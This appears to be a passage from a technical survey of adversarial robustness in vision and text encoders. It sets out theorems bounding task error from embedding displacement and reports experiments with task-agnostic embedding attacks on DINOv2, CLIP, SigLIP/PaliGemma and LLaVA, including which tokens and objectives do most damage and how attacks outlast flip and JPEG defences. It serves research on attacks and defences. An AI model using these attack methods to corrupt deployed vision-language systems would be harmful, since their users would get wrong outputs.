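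The result also depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. Subtracting the clean mean from both lists preserves any overall shift between them, but CKA subtracts each list's own mean, which removes the shift. If fog moved the embedding of every photograph by the same vector, CKA would be exactly 1, while a probe trained on clear photographs could mislabel many of the foggy ones.

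## What can be proved about embedding movement and task error

If the head is linear, basic geometry limits how much harm moving an embedding a given distance can do. Nern and colleagues used this to prove two theorems. One limits how much an attack can raise the loss, and the other gives a distance that an embedding can move in any direction without changing the predicted class. Both hold for any encoder, whatever its training.

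### A limit on the rise in loss

Let f be the encoder and W the head, so that Wf(x) is the list of class scores for a photograph x. A perturbation δ shifts the embedding by Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x). The proof shows how this shift changes the class scores and, through them, the loss.

1. The score of class i changes by wᵢ · Δ, where wᵢ is that class's row in W. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. No score can therefore change by more than c = w_max ‖Δ‖, where w_max is the length of the longest row.
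2. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −s_y + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), where s_y is the score of the correct class. If no score changes by more than c, the first part changes by at most c. The second part also changes by at most c, because every term in the sum grows or shrinks by at most a factor of eᶜ. The loss therefore rises by at most 2c, and the factor 2 is its Lipschitz constant.
3. The perturbation that raises the loss most need not be the one that moves the embedding most. But it cannot move the embedding further than the largest displacement within the budget, so that displacement can replace ‖Δ‖.
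4. Averaging over the images turns the largest displacement into the adversarial sensitivity (AS) score:

average rise in loss ≤ 2 · w_max · AS

The constants depend on the loss. If the head predicts numbers and the loss is their Euclidean distance from the correct ones, the 2 becomes 1 and w_max becomes the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

This version covers only the n images in the sample. To extend it to all images from the same source, Nern and colleagues add C √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), where C is the largest possible loss and ρ is the accepted probability of error. With 10,000 images and a 5% probability of error, this adds 0.014 C. The extension requires images that were not used to fit the encoder or the head.

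The limit is correct but very loose. Nern and colleagues fitted a linear probe for CIFAR-10 to an encoder already adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. The AS score was 0.98 and the largest norm of any row of the probe's weights was 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6. PGD raised it by 0.74. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so the limit allows results much worse than guessing. Across the paper's six combinations of encoder and task, the limit was between 12 and 55 times the measured rise.

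The limit depends on the weights, so smaller weights should reduce the damage from an attack. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalising large weights while fitting the probe. On CIFAR-10, the length of the longest weight row fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This is limited evidence for the penalty, because the comparison covers loss but not accuracy, and the loss may rise less even if the attacker changes just as many answers. For example, halving every weight halves the differences between class scores but leaves every predicted class the same, with or without an attack.

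The AS score is also the same for every task on the same images. Nern and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the orientation of simple shapes in drawings, then fitted separate heads for scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Under an L∞ attack, the rise in loss divided by the size of the head's weights was 1.20 for orientation and 3.32 for scale. An untrained network had a higher AS score under the same attack, but its loss, normalised in the same way, rose less than the trained network's on two of the four tasks.

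### A radius within which the class cannot change

The theorem about classes needs no loss function. Suppose the head predicts class y, which means that (w_y − w_j) · f(x) is positive for every rival class j. After the shift, the difference between the two scores is

(w_y − w_j) · f(x) + (w_y − w_j) · Δ

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, the second term can lower the difference by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ ‖Δ‖. Class y therefore stays ahead of class j whenever

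‖Δ‖ < (w_y − w_j) · f(x) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The right-hand side is the margin against class j. If the largest displacement within the budget is smaller than the margin against every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class, because an embedding must move at least the distance to a flat boundary to cross it. This holds whether or not the prediction is correct.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the class weights are (1, 0) for "horse" and (0, 1) for "cow", and the embedding of a horse photograph is (3, 1). The scores are 3 for "horse" and 1 for "cow", a difference of 2. The difference between the weight vectors is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the guaranteed radius is 2/1.41 = 1.41.

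A shift of (5, 5) has a length of 7.07, five times the guaranteed radius, but it runs parallel to the boundary. It moves the embedding to (8, 6), which the head still labels "horse". A shift of (−1.1, 1.1) has a length of only 1.56, but it runs straight at the boundary and moves the embedding to (1.9, 2.1), which the head labels "cow". Staying within the radius is therefore sufficient to keep the class unchanged, but not necessary. Beyond the radius, the outcome depends on how far the shift moves the embedding towards the boundary.

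In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly parallel to any given boundary. With 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically moves an embedding towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/64 of the shift's length, so the embedding could move dozens of times its margin and keep its class. Attackers do not choose random directions, but the calculation shows roughly how pessimistic the condition can be.

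### How the theorems did on real encoders

Nern and colleagues tested the condition using linear probes on their two adversarially trained encoders, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for ImageNet. Intel Image is a set of photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests, glaciers and streets.

| Encoder's training data | Task | AS score | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Images that met the condition |
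|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Every image that met the condition kept its class under attack, but the condition missed most of the robust images. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images kept their class under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

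Even the 13.4% is not certified, because the theorem requires the largest possible displacement and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

Nern and colleagues also doubled the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, 18.4% of images withstood the doubled attack, and 11.3% had met the condition at the original budget in that run. They conclude that most images that meet the condition also withstand the doubled attack. This is plausible, since these images tend to lie far from a boundary, but the two percentages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

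For the ImageNet encoder, the AS score separated the task that stayed robust from the two that did not. Accuracy under attack was 85.3% for the task with a score of 2.75, 16% for the task with 15.7, and 0% for the task with 53.2. Smaller differences in the score were much less informative. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, for example, CIFAR-10 had the lowest score but also the lowest accuracy under attack.

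Part of the collapse came from enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, which Nern and colleagues had scaled from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 for the ImageNet encoder. When they scaled them only to 128 by 128, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 92% to 86%. The AS score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. At 64 by 64, the score fell further, to 8.2, but accuracy under attack fell to 48% because the probe classified only 64% of unattacked images correctly. The score did rank the three sizes correctly by the share of accuracy that survived the attack, which was 17%, 66% and 75% from largest to smallest.

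The AS score and accuracy under attack agreed most clearly when Nern and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise or zoom blur to the CIFAR-100 images and fitted a new probe each time. The strongest noise raised the score from 0.835 to 0.949 and lowered accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 40.9%. The strongest blur raised the score to 1.195 and lowered accuracy under attack to 35.5%. These conditions favour the score because the encoder, the budget, the classes and the type of head stayed the same.

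### When fine-tuning changes the encoder

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and therefore its AS score. Nern and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders on unperturbed images and found that the original score did not predict how much robustness remained.

Full fine-tuning removed most of the robustness of the CIFAR-100 encoder, which had low scores. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on unchanged images from 70.9% to 94.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. On Intel Image, accuracy under attack fell from 56.8% to 7.5%. The ImageNet encoder improved most on the tasks where its score had been worst. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 15.8% to 38.4% on CIFAR-10. When Nern and colleagues fitted the probe first and then fine-tuned everything, accuracy under attack reached 73.9% and 44.5%, respectively. A high score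 may be a reason to fine-tune, as they suggest, but the evidence comes from two tasks and one encoder.

The theorems still hold after fine-tuning if the developer measures the fine-tuned encoder. The score alone can then be misleading, because the loss also depends on the head. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder had a score of 8.93 after full fine-tuning and 6.44 after probing followed by fine-tuning. The second version looks more stable, but the longest row of weights in its head had length 4.42 instead of 1.31, and the attack raised its loss by 14.1 instead of 8.7. Multiplying the score by this length ranks the two versions correctly on CIFAR-10 but incorrectly on Intel Image.

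Both theorems also assume a linear head. The same steps work for a nonlinear head if its Lipschitz constant replaces the weight length, but this constant is hard to compute and the resulting limit would probably be even looser.

### Why robustness might carry over from pretraining

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, offer an explanation, for a simplified network, of why adversarial training should produce an encoder that is also stable on new tasks. The theorems of Nern and colleagues do not explain this. The question matters in practice because adversarial training is slow. Xing, Lin and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network that took one hour to train normally and 20 hours adversarially. If robustness carries over, one developer can train the encoder adversarially once and everyone else can train ordinary heads on it.

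Their theory is based on sparse coding, a model in which each input is a mixture of a few features from a large set. It makes these assumptions:

- There are d possible features, and each input contains only about k of them, where k is far smaller than d. A feature that is present has a strength of at least 1/√k.
- The network does not receive the features themselves. It receives z = Mx + ξ, where x lists the feature strengths, M is a rotation and ξ is noise that is spread thinly over all d directions.
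- The correct answer depends on a weighted sum of the features, and all features have weights of similar size.
- The network has one hidden layer. Each node computes a weighted sum of the input and passes it on if its size reaches a threshold. Otherwise the node outputs zero.
- The attacker takes one small step, limited in the L2 norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

The threshold that blocks noise can also block an attack. Suppose a node responds only to wheels. A photograph of a horse contains no wheels, and the faint trace of a wheel that an attacker can add stays below the threshold, so the node outputs zero. If the node responds to both wheels and manes, the horse's mane pushes it over the threshold, and the trace of a wheel passes through as well. Mixed nodes therefore give the attacker more features to work with than "purified" nodes, which respond to only one.

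Xing and colleagues prove that an attack raises the loss by approximately the product of the attack budget, the slope of the loss, and a factor that depends on how many features the attacker can reach. With purified nodes, this factor is the length of the weight vector over the features present in the input. If all 1,000 features have weight 1 and 10 are present, the factor is √10, or about 3.2. If each feature shares all its nodes with four others, the attacker can reach up to 50 features, and the factor can rise to about 7.1. If every node were active, it would be √1,000, or about 31.6.

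Many networks, including some with mixed nodes, come close to the lowest possible loss on ordinary data, so the ordinary training objective does not favour purified ones. Xing and colleagues show that a network can come equally close to the lowest possible adversarial loss only if nearly all its nodes are purified. This result describes networks with near-minimal adversarial loss but does not prove that adversarial training finds them.

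They extend the argument to contrastive learning, which uses pairs of inputs without class labels to train an encoder to give two views of the same object a large dot product and two unrelated objects a small one. Only the unrelated pairs push the network towards purified nodes. If both inputs show a horse, adding a trace of a wheel to one hardly changes the dot product, because the other contains no wheel. If one input shows a horse and the other a car, adding the trace to the horse input can make the pair look related, but only if a mixed node lets the trace through.

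In this model, once pretraining has purified the nodes perfectly, training a head on ordinary data is enough to make the classifier robust. The theory fits the cases in which Nern and colleagues saw robustness carry over, but not their result for Fashion-MNIST, where an ordinary head on an adversarially trained ImageNet encoder had 0% accuracy under attack. One possible reason is that enlarged greyscale pictures of clothes do not consist of the features the encoder had learned to separate. Real encoders also have many layers, and there is no proof that their nodes become purified in the same sense.

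### Paraphrase attacks and the two-model theory

Text has no pixel values to limit, so attackers often require a paraphrase to stay close to the original sentence in the embedding space of a second model, the proxy, while they try to change the target model's output. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, ask how far a paraphrase can move the target's embedding if the proxy's embedding moves by at most η.

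They approximate the paraphrases near a sentence by a continuous space, in which a short vector u stands for a small change of wording. Near the original sentence, the squared displacement of the target's embedding is approximately uᵀAu and that of the proxy's embedding is uᵀBu. The matrices A and B come from the derivatives of the two encoders. The largest ratio between the two,

λ* = max over u of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

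is the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B. The attacker can move the target's embedding by about η √λ*.

A small example shows why the ratio matters. Suppose there are two kinds of rewording. A unit of the first moves the target's embedding by 2 and the proxy's by 1. A unit of the second moves the target's by 1 and the proxy's by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the attacker can use 0.1 units of the first kind and move the target by 0.2, or a whole unit of the second and move it by 1. The second kind is better for the attacker, and λ* is 100. If some rewording moved the target's embedding but not the proxy's, the ratio would have no upper limit.

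As with Nern and colleagues, the class is guaranteed not to change when the largest displacement, here η √λ*, is no greater than the margin. This condition is again sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the two kinds of rewording move the target's embedding at right angles to each other, and only the first moves it towards the decision boundary, which is 0.5 away. The largest displacement is 1, so the condition fails, but the attacker can get only 0.2 closer to the boundary and cannot change the class. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore derive a second quantity, Σ, which counts only movement towards the boundary of a particular head. In the linear approximation, the class can change exactly when η √Σ is greater than the margin.

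They tested the theory on 190 sentences that were correctly classified by FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. The proxy was a small Sentence-BERT model, which embeds sentences for comparison. They built the space of rewordings twice, once from gradual mixtures of words and once from up to 40 generated paraphrases per sentence.

Σ was never larger than λ*, but the mathematics guarantees this, so it only confirms that the calculations worked. The median ratio of λ* to Σ was about 112 for word mixtures and 30 for paraphrases. These are ratios of squared distances, so the embedding could move about 11 and 5 times as far, respectively, in its worst direction as towards the boundary. The theory's upper limits on the share of vulnerable sentences were correct but almost useless, because they reached 100% at small budgets.

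The linear approximation also predicted far more successful attacks than a search found. For the paraphrases, it predicted that an attacker could change the label of about 97% of sentences at the largest budgets. Trying all the paraphrases changed the label of about 39%, and trying only four per sentence changed 11%. The search covered few of the relevant directions, so the true share may be higher than 39%. The approximation is also doubtful at these distances, because with word mixtures it was accurate up to a proxy distance of about 0.03, and no generated paraphrase was closer than about 0.25.

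Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a single paraphrase that stays within the limit and changes the label proves that the sentence is vulnerable, while a failed search shows only that none of the candidates worked. Covering all directions evenly would take a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the attacker knows the head, a dense search along the single most harmful direction is enough in the linear approximation.

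### How vulnerability grows with the budget

The results so far concern a single input or an average at a fixed budget. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, studies how the vulnerable share grows with the budget. Huang defines an input's escape energy as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The vulnerable share at budget δ is the share of inputs whose escape energy is at most δ.

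Huang assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions inside the input space. If the budget rises from δ by a small amount t, the increase in the vulnerable share is proportional, up to constant factors, to

t^γ, with γ = (m − d) / β

Here d is the number of directions along the surface in which the escape energy stays the same, and β describes how it rises in the others, with β = 1 if it rises in proportion to distance and β = 2 if it rises with the square of distance. In the ordinary case, the energy rises in proportion to distance in one direction and stays the same in all others, so γ is 1 and doubling t doubles the increase.

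Other exponents are possible at special budgets. Suppose a cluster of images on a two-dimensional surface surrounds a single most vulnerable one. If escape energy rises in proportion to the distance from that image, γ is 2 at the budget that first reaches the cluster, and doubling t multiplies the increase by four. The formula also allows exponents below 1, which would mean extremely fast initial growth. This cannot happen at typical budgets, because the vulnerable share never falls as the budget rises, and by a theorem of Lebesgue, such a function has a finite rate of growth almost everywhere. Huang states the growth law for almost every budget, so the ordinary exponent of 1 probably matters most in practice.

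Huang's theory can measure perturbation size by embedding displacement instead of distance between inputs. It then shows that an average like the AS score leaves out how margins vary across images. Suppose an attack moves every embedding by 1 on two encoders with the same AS score. On encoder A, every image has a margin of 1.1. On encoder B, half the images have a margin of 0.5 and half have 1.7. Both encoders have an average margin of 1.1, but all of A's images are guaranteed safe and only half of B's are. If a larger budget raises the displacement to 1.2, the guarantee fails for all of A's images but still holds for half of B's. Which encoder ranks higher in a test could therefore depend on the budget used.

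The paper contains no experiments, and its results depend on twelve assumptions about the smoothness of the data, the model and the attack. Huang argues that many common networks and attacks satisfy the basic assumptions. Others would be difficult to check on a trained encoder, such as the assumption that an attack's paths from neighbouring inputs behave regularly.

A further result shows that an attack can use up its budget and fail even when a small perturbation in another direction would have worked. An attack follows its own loss, which may not lead straight to the decision boundary. If its direction is 60 degrees away from the one in which the remaining escape energy falls fastest, only half the distance it covers counts as progress, and at 90 degrees none does. Attacks from two similar inputs can also take different paths, so the same budget may be enough for one but not the other.

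## Attacks that target only the embedding

The theorems for linear heads bound the harm that moving an embedding can do. In attack experiments, researchers instead move the embedding as far as the budget allows and then check which tasks fail. The attacker has a copy of the encoder but knows nothing about the heads. This is realistic because many developers build on the same few public encoders and keep their own heads private.

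In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on 18 public image encoders, all vision transformers (ViTs) with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. A ViT produces a vector for the whole image, called the class token, and a vector for each patch of the image, called a patch token. The letter after "ViT" gives the model's size, so DINOv2 ViT-S is the small version of DINOv2 and ViT-B is the next larger one.

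### The objective and the loop

The attack turns the embedding away from its original direction:

minimise cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ ) over all allowed δ

Here μ is the average embedding of a sample of images. Subtracting it keeps a large common component from hiding a change in direction, but this centring made little difference when Pulfer and colleagues ran the attack with and without it on four encoders. Centring lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% on MAE, and by half a percentage point or less on the other three.

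The search is projected gradient descent (PGD) with this cosine as the loss and the unchanged photograph's centred embedding as a fixed reference. Pulfer and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds with a budget of 8/255, then rounded the colours to whole levels and saved the picture as an ordinary image file. The gradient is zero at the unchanged photograph and their published algorithm has no random start, so numerical rounding errors presumably move the search off that point.

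To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues set every perturbation to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. The root-mean-square change to a colour value is then about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see.

A task-level attack runs the same loop through both the encoder and the head. For a classifier and a photograph of a horse, the loss is the probability of "horse" minus the highest probability of any other class, and the attack succeeds once the loss is negative. The attacker needs the head's weights and a separate attack for every task. If the head is a language model that writes captions, each round also requires a gradient through a network that is usually much larger than the encoder.

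The embedding-level attacker still has to choose which tokens to move: the class token, the patch tokens or both.

### One perturbation against two tasks

In the main experiment, Pulfer and colleagues froze DINOv2 encoders and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes.

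Common edits did little damage to the system built on ViT-S. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered classification from 96.3% to 95.8% and segmentation from 81.4 to 81.2. Converting the photographs to greyscale left classification at 96.3%, and blurring them lowered it to 94.5%. Edits that changed the geometry did more damage. Turning the photographs upside down reduced classification to 87.9% and segmentation to 61.0, and shrinking them to 98 by 98 pixels had a similar effect. Every attack did far more damage than any of these edits.

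| Target of the attack | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 | 97.0% | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 | 11.8% | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 | 0.0% | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0% | 13.3 | 2.1% | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 | 0.0% | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 | 43.9% | 8.9 |

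Moving the patch tokens broke both tasks almost completely, although the attack used neither head. Pulfer and colleagues report relative efficiency, which is the damage from the embedding-level attack as a percentage of the damage from attacking that task's own head. On ViT-S, moving the class token lowered the segmentation score by 62.2 points and attacking the segmentation head lowered it by 72.2, so the relative efficiency was 86%. It was at least 80% in every combination in the table.

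They conclude that task-level attacks do more harm to their own task but transfer less well to others. The table supports this for attacks on the segmentation head, which left classification at 40.6%. The support is weaker for attacks on the classifier, which lowered segmentation mIoU on ViT-S to 19.8, about as far as moving the class token did. In the example pictures of these cases, the objects mostly kept their outlines but received the wrong label, and a correct outline with the wrong label does not raise mIoU.

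On ViT-B, moving the patch tokens lowered the segmentation score to 7.5, while the attack targeting segmentation directly lowered it only to 8.9. The direct attack therefore did not find the worst perturbation, and its score is only an upper bound on worst-case performance.

The embedding-level attack may also work better on DINOv2 than on other encoders. In the full comparison of 18 encoders, it did considerably less damage to the MAE and I-JEPA families than the task-level attack did.

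### Retrieval, captions, questions and depth

Pulfer and colleagues then tried tasks without a trained head, and tasks in which the head is a large language model. The retrieval task was to find other photographs of the same Oxford building, scored by mean average precision, which is high when the correct photographs come first in the list. For captioning and question answering, they attacked PaliGemma, which combines the image encoder SigLIP with the language model Gemma, but they computed the perturbation from SigLIP alone. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people.

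| Task | Encoder | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, easy queries | DINOv2 ViT-S | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| Retrieval, easy queries | DINOv2 ViT-G | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| Zero-shot classification | CLIP | 55.95% | 0.03% |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | SigLIP | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Yes/no questions | SigLIP | 95.9% | 76.0% |
| Questions with a number as the answer | SigLIP | 72.5% | 38.7% |
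| Other questions | SigLIP | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Captioning got worse even under weaker attacks. At 45 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels, CIDEr fell to 33.0. In one example, PaliGemma described a picture of three dogs beside a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse.

Accuracy seems to have fallen least on yes/no questions, but random guessing would get half of them right. The attack removed about 43% of the model's accuracy above that baseline, close to the 46% it removed on "other" questions.

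Question answering as a whole still held up much better than captioning. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same with another model, LLaVA-1.5, and suggests an explanation. When the model answered a question, it gave more of its attention (the weights a transformer uses to combine tokens) to the wording of the question, 0.47 on average compared with 0.35 for captioning, and slightly less to the image. The question narrows down the answer, so a wrong picture would matter less. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across only two tasks.

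The clearest exception to the pattern is depth estimation, in which a head predicts how far away each pixel is. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255. On ViT-S, the embedding attack raised the error from 0.49 to 1.44, while an attack on the depth head raised it to 2.60. On ViT-B, the embedding attack raised the error from 0.46 to 1.07, and the depth-head attack raised it to 2.74. By Pulfer's formula, the embedding attack's relative efficiency is only about 45% on ViT-S and 27% on ViT-B. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the fine spatial detail the task requires. For classification, the embedding attack was nearly as good as a task-level one, with a success rate of 97.9% compared with 99.9% on a ViT-B encoder at a budget of 2/255. Their own attack, which disturbs the encoder's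 attention weights, did slightly better than the embedding attack on depth and considerably better on captions, but slightly worse on classification.

### Which tokens and which distance

Large vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 usually pass the encoder's patch tokens to the language model and discard the class token. An attack on the class token therefore affects such a model only because the changed pixels also alter the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues compare this attack with one that targets the patch tokens directly. They estimate that if both attacks move their own target by the same amount, the class-token attack moves the language model's input by at most about 3/√n as much as the patch-token attack, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, this bound is about 0.19.

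Their results are consistent with the direction of this estimate. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5 scored 115.5 CIDEr on captions. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, moving the class token lowered the score to 25.5, moving both kinds of token lowered it to 10.5, and moving only the patch tokens lowered it to 7.1. Including the class token weakened the attack, presumably because part of the budget was used on a vector that the language model never received. Pulfer and colleagues saw the same order in DINOv2 classification.

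The choice of distance mattered even more. When Mei and colleagues maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed tokens instead of minimising their cosine similarity, CIDEr fell only to 39.6. This was more than five times the score under the cosine attack, although both attacks aimed for large displacement and used the same budget, encoder and tokens. They suggest that the Euclidean attack puts much of its movement into a few entries of the vector, to which the next part of the model may not be sensitive. The adversarial sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues uses Euclidean distance, so it may not capture the movement that does the most harm to a model of this kind.

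A connector translates the encoder's visual tokens into the language model's input format. Mei and colleagues prove that if a linear connector maps no direction to zero, any displacement of the embedding also moves the language model's input. For example, if the embedding moves by 50 and the connector shrinks no displacement to less than a tenth of its size, the input moves by at least 5. The proof does not cover what the language model does with this input. It also does not strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, the model they tested, because its connector is a small nonlinear network.

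*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that measures displacement after the connector. The model it attacks combines two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The paper measures after the connector because, it argues, attacking the encoders separately can waste effort on directions that the connector removes or weakens.

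### What a large displacement implies

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the tokens at each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S, and recorded the accuracy and the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed class tokens at the final layer. The results show how closely the loss of accuracy is related to the displacement of the class token.

| Tokens attacked | Layer | Final class-token cosine | Classification | Segmentation |
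|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 6 | 0.6 | 91.1% | 63.9 |
| Class | 7 | 0.5 | 82.4% | 61.2 |
| Class | 1 | 0.5 | 64.5% | 51.5 |
| Class | 11 | 0.0 | 6.2% | 22.1 |
| Class | 12 | −0.8 | 7.5% | 19.1 |
| Patch | 12 | −0.3 | 0.1% | 11.5 |

Accuracy was very low wherever the cosine had fallen to zero or below. At smaller displacements, cosine and accuracy were only loosely related. At a cosine of 0.6 (a distance of 0.89 for unit-length vectors), the classifier still labelled 91.1% of the images correctly. At 0.5, its accuracy was 82.4% or 64.5%, depending on which layer the attack had used. At the last layer, the patch-token attack turned the class token less than the class-token attack did, but harmed classification more. If the classifier also used the patch tokens, that would partly explain the difference, because the table shows only how the class token moved.

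All these experiments support the claim that moving an embedding very far is usually enough to break the tasks built on it. They do not show that an encoder protects its tasks if its embeddings can move only a little, because the researchers chose every embedding-level perturbation for how far it moved the embedding. Testing for protection would require a task-level attack that searches for the most harmful perturbation among those that keep the displacement small.

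Suppose an attack can move the horse's embedding by 5 on an ordinary encoder but only by 1 on a more stable one with the same scale. If the horse's margin is 0.5, a move of 0.6 straight at the boundary changes its label on both, so the added stability doesn't prevent the error. Nern and colleagues proved their guarantee only for displacements smaller than the margin, and attacks that succeed at large displacements provide no evidence about those smaller ones.

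### Other encoders, edited pictures and fine-tuned weights

An attacker who does not know which encoder a system uses needs a perturbation made on one encoder to work on another. Pulfer and colleagues found that this happened rarely and without a clear pattern at 40 decibels, though somewhat more often between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method. Silva and colleagues also found weak transfer, with their embedding attack on CLIP succeeding at most 11% of the time against three other vision-language models in image and text retrieval.

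Weak transfer is partly due to using plain PGD. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the encoder iBOT at 32 decibels, a root-mean-square change of 6.4 levels, and tested them on DINOv2 ViT-B, which classifies 90.5% of unchanged images correctly. PGD perturbations lowered its accuracy to 85.5%. Perturbations from the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages the gradient over many randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies of the image, lowered it to 39.2%.

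Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than in the other. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested perturbations on detectors of AI-generated images, each built on a different frozen encoder. About 56% of attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin. Only 8 to 10% transferred to DINOv2, but perturbations made on DINOv2 succeeded against CLIP in 31% of cases. Mei and colleagues found a stronger asymmetry with adversarially trained encoders. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected an adversarially trained version, while perturbations made on that version lowered ordinary CLIP's caption score from 115.5 to 38.7.

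Resizing or flipping the attacked picture can undo the effect, which Pulfer and colleagues report as a second limit. Most of the same researchers revisited this a year later in *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), and it no longer looks like much of an obstacle for the attacker. *Dithering Defense* used an embedding-level attack with a budget of 3/255 on retrieval with DINOv2 ViT-S, which scored 84.46 without an attack.

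| Edit applied to the attacked picture | Score after a PGD attack | Score after an SIA attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Horizontal flip | 82.02 | 4.02 |
| JPEG compression | 82.72 | 12.8 |
| Blur | 81.63 | 75.0 |

Mirroring the image almost completely defeated the PGD attack but barely affected the SIA attack. Blurring worked against both. Belousov and colleagues propose dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Dithering to three levels, combined with a blur tuned for the task, gave a retrieval score of 77.3 under SIA, slightly better than blur alone.

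Blurring unattacked pictures lowered PaliGemma's captioning score on another measure, SPICE, from 24.85 to 18.75. The blur result may also overstate how well blurring protects against attacks. Belousov and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence, but those attacks simulated the reduction in colour levels, not the blur. Blur has an exact gradient, so an attacker who expected it could easily account for it when optimising the attack.

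The third limit is that the attacks weaken when the encoder is fine-tuned. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations on the public version of DINOv2 and tested them on versions they had fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the frozen encoder and a trained head. It was 10.4% after low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable corrections to some of them, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Results were similar for two other encoders, with MAE at 15.6% after low-rank fine-tuning and 87.3% after full fine-tuning, and MSN at 14.0% and 84.5%.

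The 92.4% reflects the fact that perturbations computed on the old weights no longer fit the new ones, much as they fail to fit a different encoder. It does not show that full fine-tuning makes an encoder robust, since an attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could rerun the loop on them. When Nern and colleagues attacked fine-tuned weights directly, they found that full fine-tuning on ordinary images had removed most of the robustness of one of their encoders.

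### One perturbation for many pictures

AdvEncoder, an earlier attack, required less work per picture. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for a single universal perturbation that would move the embeddings of almost any photograph. They trained a small generator network on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures to turn one fixed block of random noise into the perturbation. The attacker does not need the data used to train the encoder or the head.

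The generator's training loss has three parts. The most obvious one lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings of each picture relative to its similarity to other pictures. Another rewards changes to the fine texture of the picture, and the last keeps the perturbation small. In symbols,

loss = L_embedding + 5 · L_texture + L_size

Zhou and colleagues added the texture term because they found that moving embeddings away from their starting points was not enough. An embedding may move far but stay within the region of its class, and fine-tuning can also shift the class boundaries so that an embedding that had left its class falls back into it. The layer-by-layer results for DINOv2 show the same mismatch between how far embeddings move and how much damage results.

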